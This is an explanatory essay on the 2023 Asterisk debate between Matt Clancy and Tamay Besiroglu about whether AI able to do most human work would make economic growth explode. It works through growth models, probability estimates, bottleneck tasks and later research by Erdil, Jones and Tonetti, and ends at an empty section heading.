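# The Clancy–Besiroglu debate on AI and explosive economic growth

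## What did Clancy and Besiroglu disagree about?

*The Great Inflection?* is a written debate between the economist Matt Clancy and the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu, which Asterisk Magazine published in June 2023. They argue about what would happen to the economy if AI could do most or all of the work people now do. Economists usually measure an economy by its gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what it produces in a year, and living standards by GDP per person. In the United States, GDP per person has grown by roughly 2% a year for more than a century. Besiroglu thinks sufficiently capable AI would probably push growth to at least ten times its past pace and hold it there for at least a decade, while Clancy thinks this is unlikely.

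In 2023, the prediction of explosive growth was much more popular among people working on AI than among economists. A note to the article cites a survey of economic experts in which only 20% expected AI developed over the following ten years to affect growth more than the internet had, while 61% were uncertain. The survey covered near-term AI, while the debate concerns much more advanced AI, so the economists' caution is only loosely relevant to it.

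### The two participants

Clancy studies where new technology comes from. He has a doctorate in economics from Iowa State University, where he later taught, and he worked on science policy at the US Department of Agriculture. In November 2022 he joined Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, to lead its programme on innovation policy. He also writes New Things Under the Sun, a growing collection of articles synthesising academic research on innovation, which he describes as a living literature review. Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving, and its *Matt Clancy* page lists him as Program Director for Abundance & Growth, a fund he took over in March 2025. He is also a non-resident senior fellow at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, according to its *Matt Clancy* page.

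In 2023, Besiroglu was a research scientist at MIT's computer science and AI laboratory and associate director of Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI and forecasts their economic effects. He had co-founded Epoch in 2022, Fortune reported in April 2025, when he announced that he was leaving it for a start-up called Mechanize. Welcome to the Jungle, a jobs site, lists him as Mechanize's chief executive. The company builds simulated workplaces and sells them to the leading AI labs. In these simulations, a model is given tasks such as debugging an application or adding a feature to a product, and its grade is used as a training signal. Mechanize now focuses on software engineering, but its long-term goal is to make it possible to automate all valuable work in the economy.

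Besiroglu now has a financial interest in the kind of automation he forecast. In *Announcing Mechanize Inc*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) measure their market by the total wages of the world's workers, around $60 trillion a year, and expect explosive growth if AI automates labour completely. But Besiroglu had argued for explosive growth in print almost two years before he started Mechanize, so his financial interest cannot explain how he came to that view.

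The article began with an invitation from Clara Collier, Asterisk's editor-in-chief. Clancy and Besiroglu argued in a shared Google document over a few months in the spring of 2023. Clancy's newsletter post announcing the result, *Does Advanced AI Lead to 10x Faster Economic Growth?*, describes this as arguing "in slow motion". Because neither had to answer off the cuff, the concessions each makes are presumably deliberate. They also recorded the debate for the New Things Under the Sun podcast, each performing the part he had written. The performance takes about an hour, and they then talk for another forty minutes about policy, the prospects for extremely intelligent AI, and how their own views had changed.

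### What the AI is supposed to be able to do

Besiroglu starts by saying that he wants to discuss AI "advanced enough to perform most or all tasks currently performed by humans". He means AI far more capable than GPT-4, the leading language model at the time. Such AI could, for example, run a company, design and run scientific experiments, produce and direct films, and do original philosophy.

Nearly all of that is mental work, except for running experiments, where somebody usually has to handle the equipment. Asterisk's introduction to the debate refers to "cognitive work", and Clancy told his newsletter readers that the debate was about AI able to do anything "(mental)" that a human worker can do. Clancy and Besiroglu never settle whether they are also assuming capable robots. Clancy says partway through that robots able to do physical work are "not a given". Besiroglu allows that physical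 tasks might prove hard for AI, in which case manufactured goods would stay expensive while knowledge work became cheap. Elsewhere he assumes AI can do everything a person can.

The wording matters because Clancy also claims that most tasks today require the ability to do things in the physical world. If he is right, an AI confined to mental work could not do "most or all" tasks, and he and Besiroglu are describing two different machines. With good robots, human labour might stop limiting output altogether, but without them any job that needs hands could be a bottleneck task, one that is still slow or still needs people and so limits what faster work elsewhere can achieve. Much of Clancy's case depends on bottleneck tasks of some kind. The debate would have been easier to follow if it had separated AI for cognitive tasks from AI plus advanced robots for physical ones, as the economist Charles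 Jones does in a later essay, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*.

The phrase "most or all" is also imprecise, because it covers both an AI that can do 90% of tasks and one that can do every task. Clancy and Besiroglu agree that growth could behave very differently in these two cases, and a good part of their argument is about how the last tasks that AI can't do would affect overall growth.

### How fast is explosive?

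Besiroglu defines explosive growth for the debate as growth at no less than ten times the annual rate of the past century, sustained for at least a decade. Clancy puts the threshold at 20% a year for ten years, because GDP per person grew by about 2% a year over the twentieth century.

Growth compounds, which makes the difference between the two rates larger than it looks. Ten years at 2% multiply income by 1.02 to the tenth power, or about 1.22. Ten years at 20% multiply it by 1.2 to the tenth power, or about 6.2. To find how long an economy growing at 2% would need for the same gain, divide the logarithm of 6.2 by the logarithm of 1.02, which gives about 92 years. Clancy rounds this to 90 and observes that ninety years were once enough to get from covered wagons to rocket ships. The same arithmetic for a few other rates looks like this:

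| Growth per year | Income after ten years (start = 1) | Years at 2% for the same gain | Years for income to triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.2 | 10 | 55 |
| 5% | 1.6 | 25 | 23 |
| 10% | 2.6 | 48 | 12 |
| 20% | 6.2 | 92 | 6 |
| 30% | 13.8 | 132 | 4 |

The 30% row is there because Besiroglu used that figure soon afterwards in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), a longer treatment of the same question written with his Epoch colleague Ege Erdil. They count growth as explosive when gross world product, the total output of the world economy in a year, exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. Comparing output with its earlier peak excludes rebounds after a disaster.

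That differs from Clancy's version in several ways. Clancy counts output per person, while the paper counts total output, which also rises with population. Erdil and Besiroglu put long-run growth in total output at about 3% a year, and ten times that is 30%. Their test has no minimum duration, so a single year could meet it, while the debate's version requires ten. Their test also applies to the whole world, and a boom confined to a few rich countries could show up in their national accounts well before it raised global growth to that level.

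Suppose gross world product grew by 25% a year for a decade while the population grew by 1%. Output per person would then rise by almost 24% a year. This would easily count as explosive growth under Clancy's definition, but not under the paper's. Besiroglu isn't consistent about the definition during the debate either, and at one point speaks of gross world product growing by about 20%. These differences don't determine whether either man is right, because both are arguing about growth roughly ten times faster than usual. But the probabilities people give for "explosive growth" in different places are not always for the same outcome.

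The threshold matters more to Clancy than the choice of measure. In a later interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he called growth of 20% a year "very ambitious" but said 10% at least had some precedent, in the Asian economies that grew fastest while catching up with richer countries. He and Besiroglu might have disagreed much less about 10% growth.

### The probabilities

Besiroglu puts the chance that AI matching human capacities "both in generality and capability" arrives this century at about 80%, citing forecasts by Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson, work at Epoch and a survey of experts. If such AI arrives, he puts the chance of explosive growth at 65%, while Clancy puts it at 10% to 20%, "depending on how I'm feeling". If explosive growth does happen, Clancy mostly expects a rate of around 20%, near the low end of what counts as explosive, rather than 50% or 100%.

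Clancy does not estimate the chance that the AI will arrive, and the debate does not depend on one, because the disagreement is about what follows if it does. Besiroglu gives an 80% chance that the AI arrives this century and a 65% chance of explosive growth if it does, so the chance of both is 52%, though the explosive growth could come after this century. Erdil and Besiroglu reach a similar estimate by a different method, calling the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth before 2100 "about even", despite using the higher 30% threshold. If Clancy accepted the 80% figure, his combined estimate would be between 8% and 16%.

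Besiroglu's 65% and Clancy's 15% may not rest on the same condition. Besiroglu's figure applies to a transition to an era in which AI *automates* the vast majority of human tasks. Elsewhere in the debate, the condition is only that somebody has developed AI *able* to do them. Those events could be decades apart, and many of Clancy's reasons for doubt, such as licensing rules and slow adoption, concern the period between them. An economy that has already automated the vast majority of its tasks has overcome most of those obstacles, however long that took. Some of the gap between the two estimates may therefore come from the two men picturing different starting points.

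The disagreement was probably not only about timing. The interviewer for 80,000 Hours asked Clancy whether explosive growth would come eventually, once the hard problems were solved. Clancy found it very plausible that machines would end up doing nearly everything, perhaps better than people. He still doubted that growth would then explode, because a rich society might care most about things that machines cannot supply. He also stood by his estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of explosive growth, which he called a "weird middle ground" between the enthusiasts and the sceptics.

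A third estimate falls between theirs. In a 2021 report that Erdil and Besiroglu summarise, Davidson tentatively gave a 30% chance of explosive growth this century, conditional on sufficiently advanced AI and using a threshold of 30% a year. This is closer to Clancy's estimate than to Besiroglu's, even though Besiroglu relies partly on Davidson's work.

By the end of the debate, Besiroglu sounds less sure than his opening figure suggests. He thinks economic history and several growth models support the case for explosive growth, but a number of plausible obstacles count against it. He concludes that any probability from 25% to 75% is reasonable, conditional on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across the board). His own estimate of 65% is within that range. Clancy's estimate is still below it, but the top of his range, 20%, is only five percentage points short, and it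 would be hard to name an observation that fits 20% but not 25%.

Besiroglu has not changed his mind on the main point since. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, introducing an interview with him and Erdil in April 2025, described both as convinced that explosive growth is coming. Their timelines were longer than those of many others in AI. In the interview, published with a transcript as *AGI is still 30 years away*, Erdil guessed that AI would be able to do literally everything a remote worker does by around 2045, and Besiroglu guessed about five years earlier. Remote work excludes anything that needs a body, so it is clear, at least here, what kind of AI they meant.

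### What they agree on

Clancy thinks it "very likely" that growth will pick up once AI is used throughout the economy, and he expects AI of the kind Besiroglu describes to be transformative. He also grants that Besiroglu describes the growth models fairly, and he tells his newsletter readers that some pretty mainstream models imply explosive growth. But he objects to using those models so far outside the conditions that economists built them to explain. Besiroglu agrees that reality is messy and that explosive growth most likely requires automation either to accelerate or to become complete.

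Clancy and Besiroglu therefore say little about growth between 2% and 20% a year. Clancy expects growth to be faster but never says by how much. If AI raised it to 5% a year for a decade, incomes would rise by 63% instead of 22%. Clancy would then have been right about the question they debated, even though most people would have noticed a change in the economy.

Clancy closes by proposing that the two meet again once GDP per person has tripled, "whether that takes a few years or a few decades", to see what each got right and wrong. Tripling would take about 55 years at 2% annual growth, which from 2023 means the late 2070s, and about six years at 20%. Besiroglu's definition requires the rapid growth to last a decade, so if growth jumped to 20% tomorrow, they would meet about four years before the definition could be satisfied.

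## Why would AI that replaces human labour make growth explode?

Besiroglu's main argument starts from the fact that an economy cannot readily buy more labour. A firm can order more machines, but a country that wants more workers has to wait for people to have children and raise them. If AI could do people's work, the economy could spend part of its output on running copies of AI systems as digital workers. The extra output from these workers would pay for still more of them.

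### The feedback loop

Besiroglu begins with a point he credits to the Nobel-winning economist Paul Romer, that any number of people can use an idea without leaving less of it for anyone else. The chain rule in calculus and the Python programming language are examples. Most goods get scarcer with use, as a building does when more people share it and each has less room.

If an economy doubles its workers and its capital (machines, tools and buildings), its output more than doubles, which economists call increasing returns to scale. The new workers could roughly double output just by copying what the old ones do in identical workplaces. But some of the new workers are researchers, and their discoveries make everybody more productive. Increasing returns are a property of the semi-endogenous growth model, in which growth comes from researchers' new ideas and each idea is harder to find than the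 last.

For most of history, people used extra output to feed more children. A larger population had more ideas, which raised output and fed a still larger population. With increasing returns, this loop made growth speed up. Davidson (2021) had already made this argument in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, pointing out that over the past 10,000 years people could build up labour, capital and technology.

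The loop broke when richer people stopped having more children. Incomes rose instead, and growth settled at a rate that depends on how fast the population grows. Erdil and Besiroglu put growth in total output at about 1.5 times population growth, although their equations, with the same parameter values, give about 2.4 times. If the population grows by 1% or 2% a year, either multiple means that output grows by a few per cent a year.

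AI that could replace human labour would restore the loop, with digital workers in place of children. It would not have to be smarter or faster than people. Artificial wombs or a machine for duplicating people might have a similar effect, as Besiroglu points out in *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, a September 2024 interview on the podcast Hear This Idea.

He thinks this is also why electricity, the chemical industry and computers never made growth explode. They took over some human work, but the number of workers and inventors still depended on births. In 2024 he thought most economically useful computation still happened in human brains, so he was not surprised that computers had changed growth so little.

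### How strong does the feedback have to be?

If ideas get harder to find quickly enough, the loop could fizzle out. Erdil and Besiroglu work out the condition from two equations, one for output and one for productivity:

Y = A × K^β

growth rate of A ∝ I^λ ÷ A^φ

Here Y is output, and K is everything the economy can increase by investing: machines, buildings and, with capable enough AI, digital workers. A is productivity, which rises as people find better ideas. The exponent β determines how much output rises when K grows and A stays constant. Doubling K doubles output if β is 1, but less than doubles it if β is lower, perhaps because land or energy is running short.

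In the second equation, I is investment in research. The exponent λ measures how much faster ideas arrive when research investment rises, and φ measures how much progress slows as productivity rises and the easy discoveries run out. Productivity can keep growing steadily only if research investment grows enough to cancel that slowdown. In the long run, productivity therefore grows in proportion to research investment raised to the power λ/φ.

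Growth accelerates if λ/φ + β is greater than 1. Erdil and Besiroglu take λ/φ to be about 0.32, based on an estimate for the US economy by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. At that value, doubling research investment eventually multiplies productivity by 2^0.32, or about 1.25. With β at 1, doubling every input doubles output through K and multiplies it by 1.25 through A, so output rises to about 2.5 times its original level.

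Today's economy fails the test because investment can add capital but not workers. In their calculations labour accounts for 70% of output, which leaves β at about 0.3 for capital alone. Adding 0.32 for λ/φ gives about 0.62, well short of 1. If AI can replace workers, investment can add labour too, and β then needs to exceed only 0.68. If β is exactly 1, any positive value of λ/φ is enough. That helps Besiroglu's case because there is little evidence on λ/φ. He reckons the economy-wide productivity data amount to effectively three data points.

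A shortage of something that investment cannot increase, such as land, would lower β. Erdil and Besiroglu note that built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million habitable square kilometres. Even if output could grow only in proportion to built-up land, it could grow at 20% a year for more than twenty years before habitable land ran out.

The bigger gap in the argument is that accelerating growth need not be fast. If λ is 1 and φ is 3.1, which gives the ratio of 0.32, and β is 1, the growth formula in their appendix implies that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by only about 18%. An economy that entered the loop growing at 3% a year would take about 120 years to reach 30%, while one that entered at 20% would take about seven. For growth to explode within a few decades, then, it has to jump when digital workers first become available.

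### Growth from digital workers alone

Erdil and Besiroglu have a separate calculation that produces such a jump, and it does not need any new ideas. Technology stands still, and the economy simply builds more digital workers and more equipment for them to use. With figures for the US economy in 2019, they get:

g ≈ 1262 × s ÷ c^0.7

Here g is the growth rate, s is the share of output that the economy saves and invests, and c is the dollar cost of a digital worker that can do one person's work.

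To estimate that cost, they use the researcher Joseph Carlsmith's best guess that a human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 computing operations a second, or about 3 × 10^22 a year. At 2023 prices, a dollar bought roughly 2 × 10^18 operations. An AI as efficient as the brain would therefore cost about $15,000. If the economy saved a fifth of its output, a typical rate for a Western country, it would grow by 30% a year.

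Carlsmith's higher estimates for the brain run to 10^16 operations a second. That makes a digital worker cost $150,000, and growth at the same saving rate falls to 6%. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that explosive growth then "looks unlikely" at current prices. Their formula gives these results for a range of costs:

| Cost of a digital worker | Growth if the economy saves a fifth of output | Saving needed for 20% growth | Saving needed for 30% growth |
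|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 30% | 13% | 20% |
| $30,000 | 19% | 22% | 32% |
| $100,000 | 8% | 50% | 75% |
| $150,000 | 6% | 67% | 100% |

Besiroglu told Hear This Idea that digital workers costing around $100,000 a year could still produce explosive growth if the economy invested enough of its income. By this formula, the economy would have to invest at least half of everything it produces.

The table also leaves out depreciation, which Erdil and Besiroglu treat as negligible next to growth of 30%, although they assume that a chip lasts three years when they price computing. If 30% of digital workers wore out each year, growth in the $15,000 case would fall from 30% to about 9%, because most of the investment would go toward replacements. They say in a footnote that an economy could make up for this by saving 40% of its output, as some in East Asia have done. A delay of about three years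 in turning savings into working machines would cut growth in their model from 30% to about 19%, even without depreciation. The $15,000 also excludes the cost of robot bodies.

On the other hand, computing is getting cheaper. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a trend in which its price halves about every two and a half years. If that continued, a tenfold underestimate for the brain would delay the result by about eight years. They also see no reason why software should stop at the brain's level of efficiency, though they admit that heavy demand for chips could raise prices.

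It is less clear what this extra output would consist of. Without new ideas, an economy can only make more of what it already makes, and people may not want six times as much of it. Erdil and Besiroglu agree that explosive growth would be much harder if AI could not speed up research. But they point out that most people live far below the standard of their country's richest residents. Raising everyone to that standard would multiply output many times without any new technology.

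### Farming and the Industrial Revolution

Clancy and Besiroglu agree that growth has accelerated this much before. Farming societies probably grew much faster than hunter-gatherers, and growth rose roughly tenfold again with the Industrial Revolution. Besiroglu concludes that acceleration is something of a historical norm and the steady growth of the past century is the exception. In 2023 Clancy replied only that people don't usually credit those accelerations to a sudden influx of intelligence.

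Clancy gave a better reply a year later, speaking to 80,000 Hours. Industrial-era growth averaged about 1.6% a year, compared with perhaps 0.1% in the preceding centuries. He looked for growth at the industrial rate in the economist Angus Maddison's estimates for 1200 to 1600, and found it about a third of the time. Some runs averaged that rate for around thirty years, but later setbacks wiped out the gains. So the Industrial Revolution sustained a rate of growth that had occurred before, whereas AI would have to produce a rate that leading economies do not reach even in their best years.

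This weakens the precedent, but some of those good medieval years were presumably recoveries from famine, plague or war, so Erdil and Besiroglu's rule against counting recoveries would remove part of Clancy's third. The thirty-year runs are harder to dismiss. Still, Besiroglu's model describes the long-run trend, which did rise at least tenfold.

The historical data are poor. Besiroglu says much of the population data goes back to a compilation from the 1970s, and he thinks it is unclear whether growth accelerated smoothly or moved through a few distinct stages. Increasing returns would most naturally produce a smooth acceleration, while distinct stages would leave more room for other causes, such as better institutions, which he thinks matter but explain the long pattern less well than increasing returns do.

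History also gives some reason to doubt Besiroglu's argument. Growth rates rose about thirtyfold from the early farming era until population stopped keeping pace with output. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that if such obstacles occur about once every thirtyfold rise, there is a 40% chance of meeting another before growth rates rise another tenfold. They think the real chance is substantially lower, because no particular obstacle looks severe enough to prevent that rise.

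### Can anyone trust the models this far?

Clancy's broader objection would apply even if all the parameters were right. Economic models are heavily simplified, and economists choose simplifications that do little harm in the cases they want to explain. Nobody can check whether these simplifications would also do little harm in an economy growing ten times faster. Clancy therefore trusts the models to show which way growth will move, but not how far. He told 80,000 Hours that even growth of 5% a year would be "crazy".

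His example is the early growth models of Robert Solow and others, which implied that countries with little capital would attract investment and quickly catch up with rich ones. A sceptic at the time could have listed many practical obstacles, and a defender of the models could have answered that the gap in capital was large enough to overcome them, but the sceptic would have been right about most countries.

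Besiroglu does not claim that the models are reliable when extrapolated this far, and his paper with Erdil lists extrapolation as a reason for caution. He argues that unreliable models justify uncertainty rather than confidence that growth will stay ordinary. This argument works well against someone who is sure growth will stay at 2%, but less well against Clancy, who does not rule out explosive growth. Where the models cannot be trusted, Clancy relies on the past century and Besiroglu on the past ten thousand years, and neither period contains anything much like AI.

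The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) takes a view close to Clancy's, describing the reports by Davidson and by Erdil and Besiroglu as useful thought experiments with limited methods. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, found that a newer Epoch model produces surges in growth more easily than expected. More modelling will not settle the matter, however, because Clancy doubts whether such results carry over to the real economy.

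Clancy also concludes that if reasoning alone can predict little about an unfamiliar world, then intelligence is less powerful than AI enthusiasts suppose, and vastly more of it may change less than they expect. Erdil accepts much of the premise. He told Patel in 2025 that abstract reasoning is less powerful than many people believe, because the world contains too much detail to work out in advance. But he does not think this will hold AI back, since a larger economy can run more experiments and collect more data.

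### What Besiroglu has said since

Besiroglu became somewhat more confident after the debate. In 2024 he put the chance of explosive growth at about 75% if AI can replace most human workers, and said the argument from increasing returns had influenced him most. He also put the chance of very high growth this century at close to 80%, without assuming that such AI arrives. The second estimate should be lower than the first, unless he thinks growth could explode without such AI.

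By April 2025 Besiroglu was putting more weight on building things. He told Patel that "intelligence explosion" was not a useful concept, and that using it was like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion" even though farming, transport, law, finance and cities were all changing together. Erdil added that research is necessary but matters less than some other things that have to grow.

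Both men also doubted that AI could set off runaway progress just by improving its own software. Besiroglu and his colleagues had studied this using records of proposed improvements to the chess program Stockfish. They found that when research effort grew twice as fast, the program improved slightly less than twice as fast. In 2024 Besiroglu thought a feedback loop might start in software before it reached the wider economy. A year later he called the evidence ambiguous and stressed that AI researchers also need computing power for their experiments.

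He blames much of economists' scepticism on their unwillingness to imagine AI that can broadly replace workers. In the abstract for his October 2025 Stanford Digital Economy Lab talk, *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future*, he contrasts economists who expect about 2% growth more or less indefinitely with AI researchers who expect structures enclosing whole stars. His explanation does not fit Clancy, who accepts the premise of such AI and still doubts that growth would explode.

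Besiroglu's estimate of potential growth has, if anything, gone up. He told Patel that an H100, a leading AI chip at the time, cost about $30,000 and performed roughly as many operations a second as the brain. With software as good as the brain's, it could earn a human wage of $50,000 to $100,000 a year and quickly pay for itself, so he expected output to double in about a year. Output would grow that fast only if the economy reinvested nearly everything it produced. At $30,000 per digital worker and a saving rate of a fifth, his 2023 formula gives a doubling time of nearly four years, even ignoring chip wear.

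## Does a century of automation with steady growth count against the prediction?

Clancy points out that a long history of automation has not made American growth accelerate. Machines now unload many of the ships that dockworkers used to empty by hand, robots have replaced many assembly-line workers, and electronic computers do the sums that human "computers" once did. In principle, firms could have built as many of these machines as they liked, and the displaced workers did move into other jobs. Yet incomes kept rising by about 2% a year. Clancy doesn't see why automating mental work should turn out differently.

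### How automation can leave growth unchanged

To explain the pattern, Clancy uses a model from Aghion, Jones and Jones's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). In his sketch of it, inventing new technology requires completing every one of an enormous number of tasks, from developing theories to working out how to manufacture and distribute the results. Invention also gets harder over time, so each task needs 1% more hours every year to keep progress at the same pace.

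Suppose machines take over half the tasks involved in invention and do them almost instantly. If the displaced workers stop working, invention goes no faster, because the other half of the tasks take as long as before. If they retrain, each remaining task gets twice as many people and takes half the time, so invention goes twice as fast.

Now suppose machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks every year, as in the original model. This frees 1% of the workforce, so each task still done by people gets about 1% more of them, which offsets the extra hours it needs. Growth stays at 2%, and after a century people are still doing 37% of the tasks. If machines instead took over 1% of the original list each year, growth would speed up as fewer tasks remained, and people would have nothing left to do after a century.

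Clancy gives a longer explanation in *What if we could automate invention?*, an article for his newsletter. In his example, machines take over 2.3% of the remaining tasks each year and the number of inventors grows by 0.7%. After a century, machines do 90% of the tasks, but technology advances no faster than it did at the start. The speed of progress depends on how quickly machines are taking over tasks, not on how many they already do, unless they do all of them, which starts the feedback loop between output and digital workers.

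In this model, then, either much faster automation or complete automation could produce explosive growth. Clancy does not say how much faster, but his assumptions imply that raising growth from 2% to 20% would require invention to go ten times as fast, which means leaving people with a tenth of the tasks. Faster progress would also use up the easy inventions sooner, so machines would have to keep taking over nearly a tenth of people's remaining tasks each year. After a decade, people would be doing about 4% of the original tasks. So even in Clancy's sketch, growth could explode for a decade while people still had some essential work to do.

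The model's steady growth is also fragile because, according to Aghion and colleagues, it requires automation to be the only kind of technological progress. In practice the machines improve too, as when farmers went from ploughs to tractors and then to combine harvesters. With such improvements, growth would generally not be steady, and in one of their simulations it rises faster and faster.

Clancy thinks the most critical assumption is that researchers cannot make up for doing less of one task by doing more of another. If they could make just as many discoveries with fewer experiments and more data analysis, a machine that could only analyse data might be almost as useful as one that could do everything. He thinks many tasks in innovation are bottlenecks, but this is his judgement rather than a result of the model.

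### How much could the remaining human tasks hold back?

Besiroglu replies that bottlenecks would limit the value of digital workers, but that it would still be substantial. He estimates that if AI automated 75% of all tasks, the economy might need ten times as many digital workers to get the same effect as doubling all human inputs. But he expects their numbers to grow at least that much. He thinks automation could raise output by "one or two orders of magnitude" (ten to a hundred times) even if people kept the other 25% of tasks. This would be a level effect, or one-time gain, but growth would be explosive during the rise unless it was spread over something like a century.

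In Clancy's sketch, automation speeds up invention, while in Besiroglu's reply it lets the economy produce more with the technology it already has. Both could happen together. If machines suddenly took over three quarters of all work, output would jump and invention would go four times as fast. Growth would rise from 2% to 8%, then fall back as inventions became harder.

The size of the jump depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), a measure of how well more of one task makes up for less of another. At zero it cannot make up for it at all, and below one every task remains essential. Erdil and Besiroglu derive a formula for the case in which machines do their share of the tasks in unlimited quantities and every worker moves to the tasks that still need people. If people keep a share f of the tasks, output rises by a factor of:

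(1/f)^(1/(1−σ))

When σ is zero, the human tasks limit output, and each gets 1/f times as many workers as before. Abundant machine output makes up for some of the remaining scarcity if σ is higher.

Neither Besiroglu nor Clancy tries the formula with a quarter of tasks left to people, but it provides a test of Besiroglu's claim. The last column below gives the longest the gain could take to arrive if growth is to average 20% a year:

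| σ | Output afterwards (start = 1) | Years in which the gain must arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 1/3 | 8 | 11 |
| 1/2 | 16 | 15 |
| 2/3 | 64 | 23 |

Besiroglu's ten- to hundredfold gain corresponds to a σ of roughly 0.4 to 0.7. Lower values weaken his reply, because the debate's definition requires at least ten years of 20% growth, which would multiply output by 6.2. If σ is below about 0.24, the gain is too small to meet that definition by itself, however fast it arrives. If σ is one third, the gain is enough for about eleven years of explosive growth. Ordinary background growth of 2% would extend the periods in the table by one to three years.

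Economists disagree about σ in this range. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates for the US economy of 0.45 to 0.87, and say that values below about a third would prevent massive gains. Those estimates measure how easily capital replaces labour. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, argue that such estimates are an upper bound on σ. When wages rise, firms switch more tasks to machines, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks are. Their March 2026 draft uses a σ of 0.3. By July they were using 0.2, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post that criticises their conclusions.

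A low σ can make even very large advances appear to add little to output. Jones counts cognitive labour as half of the economy's inputs, yet in the published version of his essay on AI and the economy, replacing all of it raises GDP by only 19%, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). This matches a σ of 0.2 if none of the displaced workers move to other tasks. If they all moved, as they do in Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, output would rise by about 140%. The 19% is therefore like the first step in Clancy's example, in which the displaced workers stay at home. It might describe the first few years, before office workers had retrained as electricians or nurses, but it is too low an estimate of the eventual gain.

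The formula also has weaknesses in the other direction. It treats machine output as unlimited, but Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the computing hardware in the world could run at most about 100 million digital workers, fewer than the number of people in the American workforce. They also admit having little basis for choosing f and that the gains might arrive too slowly. They consider this argument less robust than their others.

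### Why might AI automate work faster than earlier machines?

Besiroglu argues that most earlier technologies automated only a small part of production, and that firms often had to make many expensive changes at once to use them. An AI that can do anything a person can could take over many tasks together, with fewer changes. Engineers also had to design each earlier machine, while AI developers can get much of the same improvement by training models with more computing power, which anyone with enough money can buy. Besiroglu expects there will be enough computing power to automate 90% of tasks no more than a few decades after there is enough to automate the first 20%.

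Besiroglu also expects investors to concentrate on bottleneck tasks, because those tasks become more valuable as the rest get cheaper. Clancy agrees they will, but says they always have. Rising wages gave firms a growing reason to automate during the twentieth century, and research spending rose greatly, but the rate of economic growth did not increase.

As evidence for speed, Besiroglu says that the computing power used to train AI systems had doubled every six months for a decade, making it roughly 100 million times larger. These figures don't agree, because twenty doublings in ten years give an increase of only about one million times. At that pace, a 100-million-fold increase would take more than thirteen years.

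Clancy uses the same 100-million figure to reply that all this extra computing power had not made the economy grow any faster. His argument would be just as strong if the rise were only a millionfold. But that decade does little to test Besiroglu's prediction, which is about what will happen once AI can do most jobs. Even in 2023, AI systems could do few jobs without help.

Jones and Tonetti have better evidence of the same kind. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. As computing became abundant, its price fell faster than its use grew, as we would expect if σ is below one. But most of those computers needed somebody to decide what to do with them, while a digital worker of the kind Besiroglu imagines would not.

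AI has improved very quickly since the debate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2025, METR found that this length was about an hour for the best model and had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. This supports Besiroglu's view that AI can take over a wide range of work in quick succession, at least in software, where most of METR's tasks come from. It is much weaker evidence about nursing or construction, and a firm cannot simply hand over a job to a model that fails at it half the time.

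### Was past automation weak, or just steady?

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how much of past growth came from automation. They had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in several parts of the American economy and estimate when machines took over each one. By these estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year, at a fairly stable rate, much as in Clancy's sketch. If Besiroglu's move from 20% to 90% of tasks automated took thirty years, the rate would be about 7% a year, or four times as fast.

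Machines also improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if firms had automated nothing more after 1950, the economy would have lost at least 87% of its later growth in productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital). On their figures, automation produced most of the productivity growth, and growth stayed steady because automation continued at a steady rate. Steady growth therefore does not show that automation has little effect.

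These results rely heavily on ChatGPT's estimates, and Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic". If automation actually happened at half the estimated rate, the minimum advantage of machines over people in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and most of their explanation no longer holds.

They then use the results to simulate the future with a model in which new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and some of the extra output funds research into more ideas. In one simulation, automation continues much as it has in private business since 1950, and growth rises only to about 2.5% a year after roughly half a century. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been at the old growth rate. The figure is 15% in the slides for a May 2026 talk by Jones, also called *A.I. and Our Economic Future*.

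In the other simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth reaches 13% by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In the slides, incomes are 1.5, 3.2 and 23.5 times the old trend at three successive points, which appear to be 2030, 2040 and 2050. If those are the dates, income per person grows about ninefold in the 2040s, or roughly 24% a year. That would be explosive growth by the debate's definition, in a model that Jones and Tonetti built to show how bottlenecks slow growth. But they describe their two simulations as extremes and expect something in between. The fast simulation also has growth above 4% from its start in 2020, and the American economy has been growing much more slowly than that.

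The slow simulation is more relevant to Clancy's argument from history. Jones and Tonetti ran it under three different assumptions about the last few tasks. If machines eventually take over all of them, growth explodes. If people always keep 3%, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year. If the human share keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, growth rises towards 19% a year. Yet for the next 75 years the three paths are indistinguishable. A long period of nearly steady growth could therefore come before any of these outcomes, so we can't use the past century to predict which one will follow. The simulation does give Clancy some support for the next few decades, since growth is slow on all three paths until well after 2060.

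### Why do the newer models disagree?

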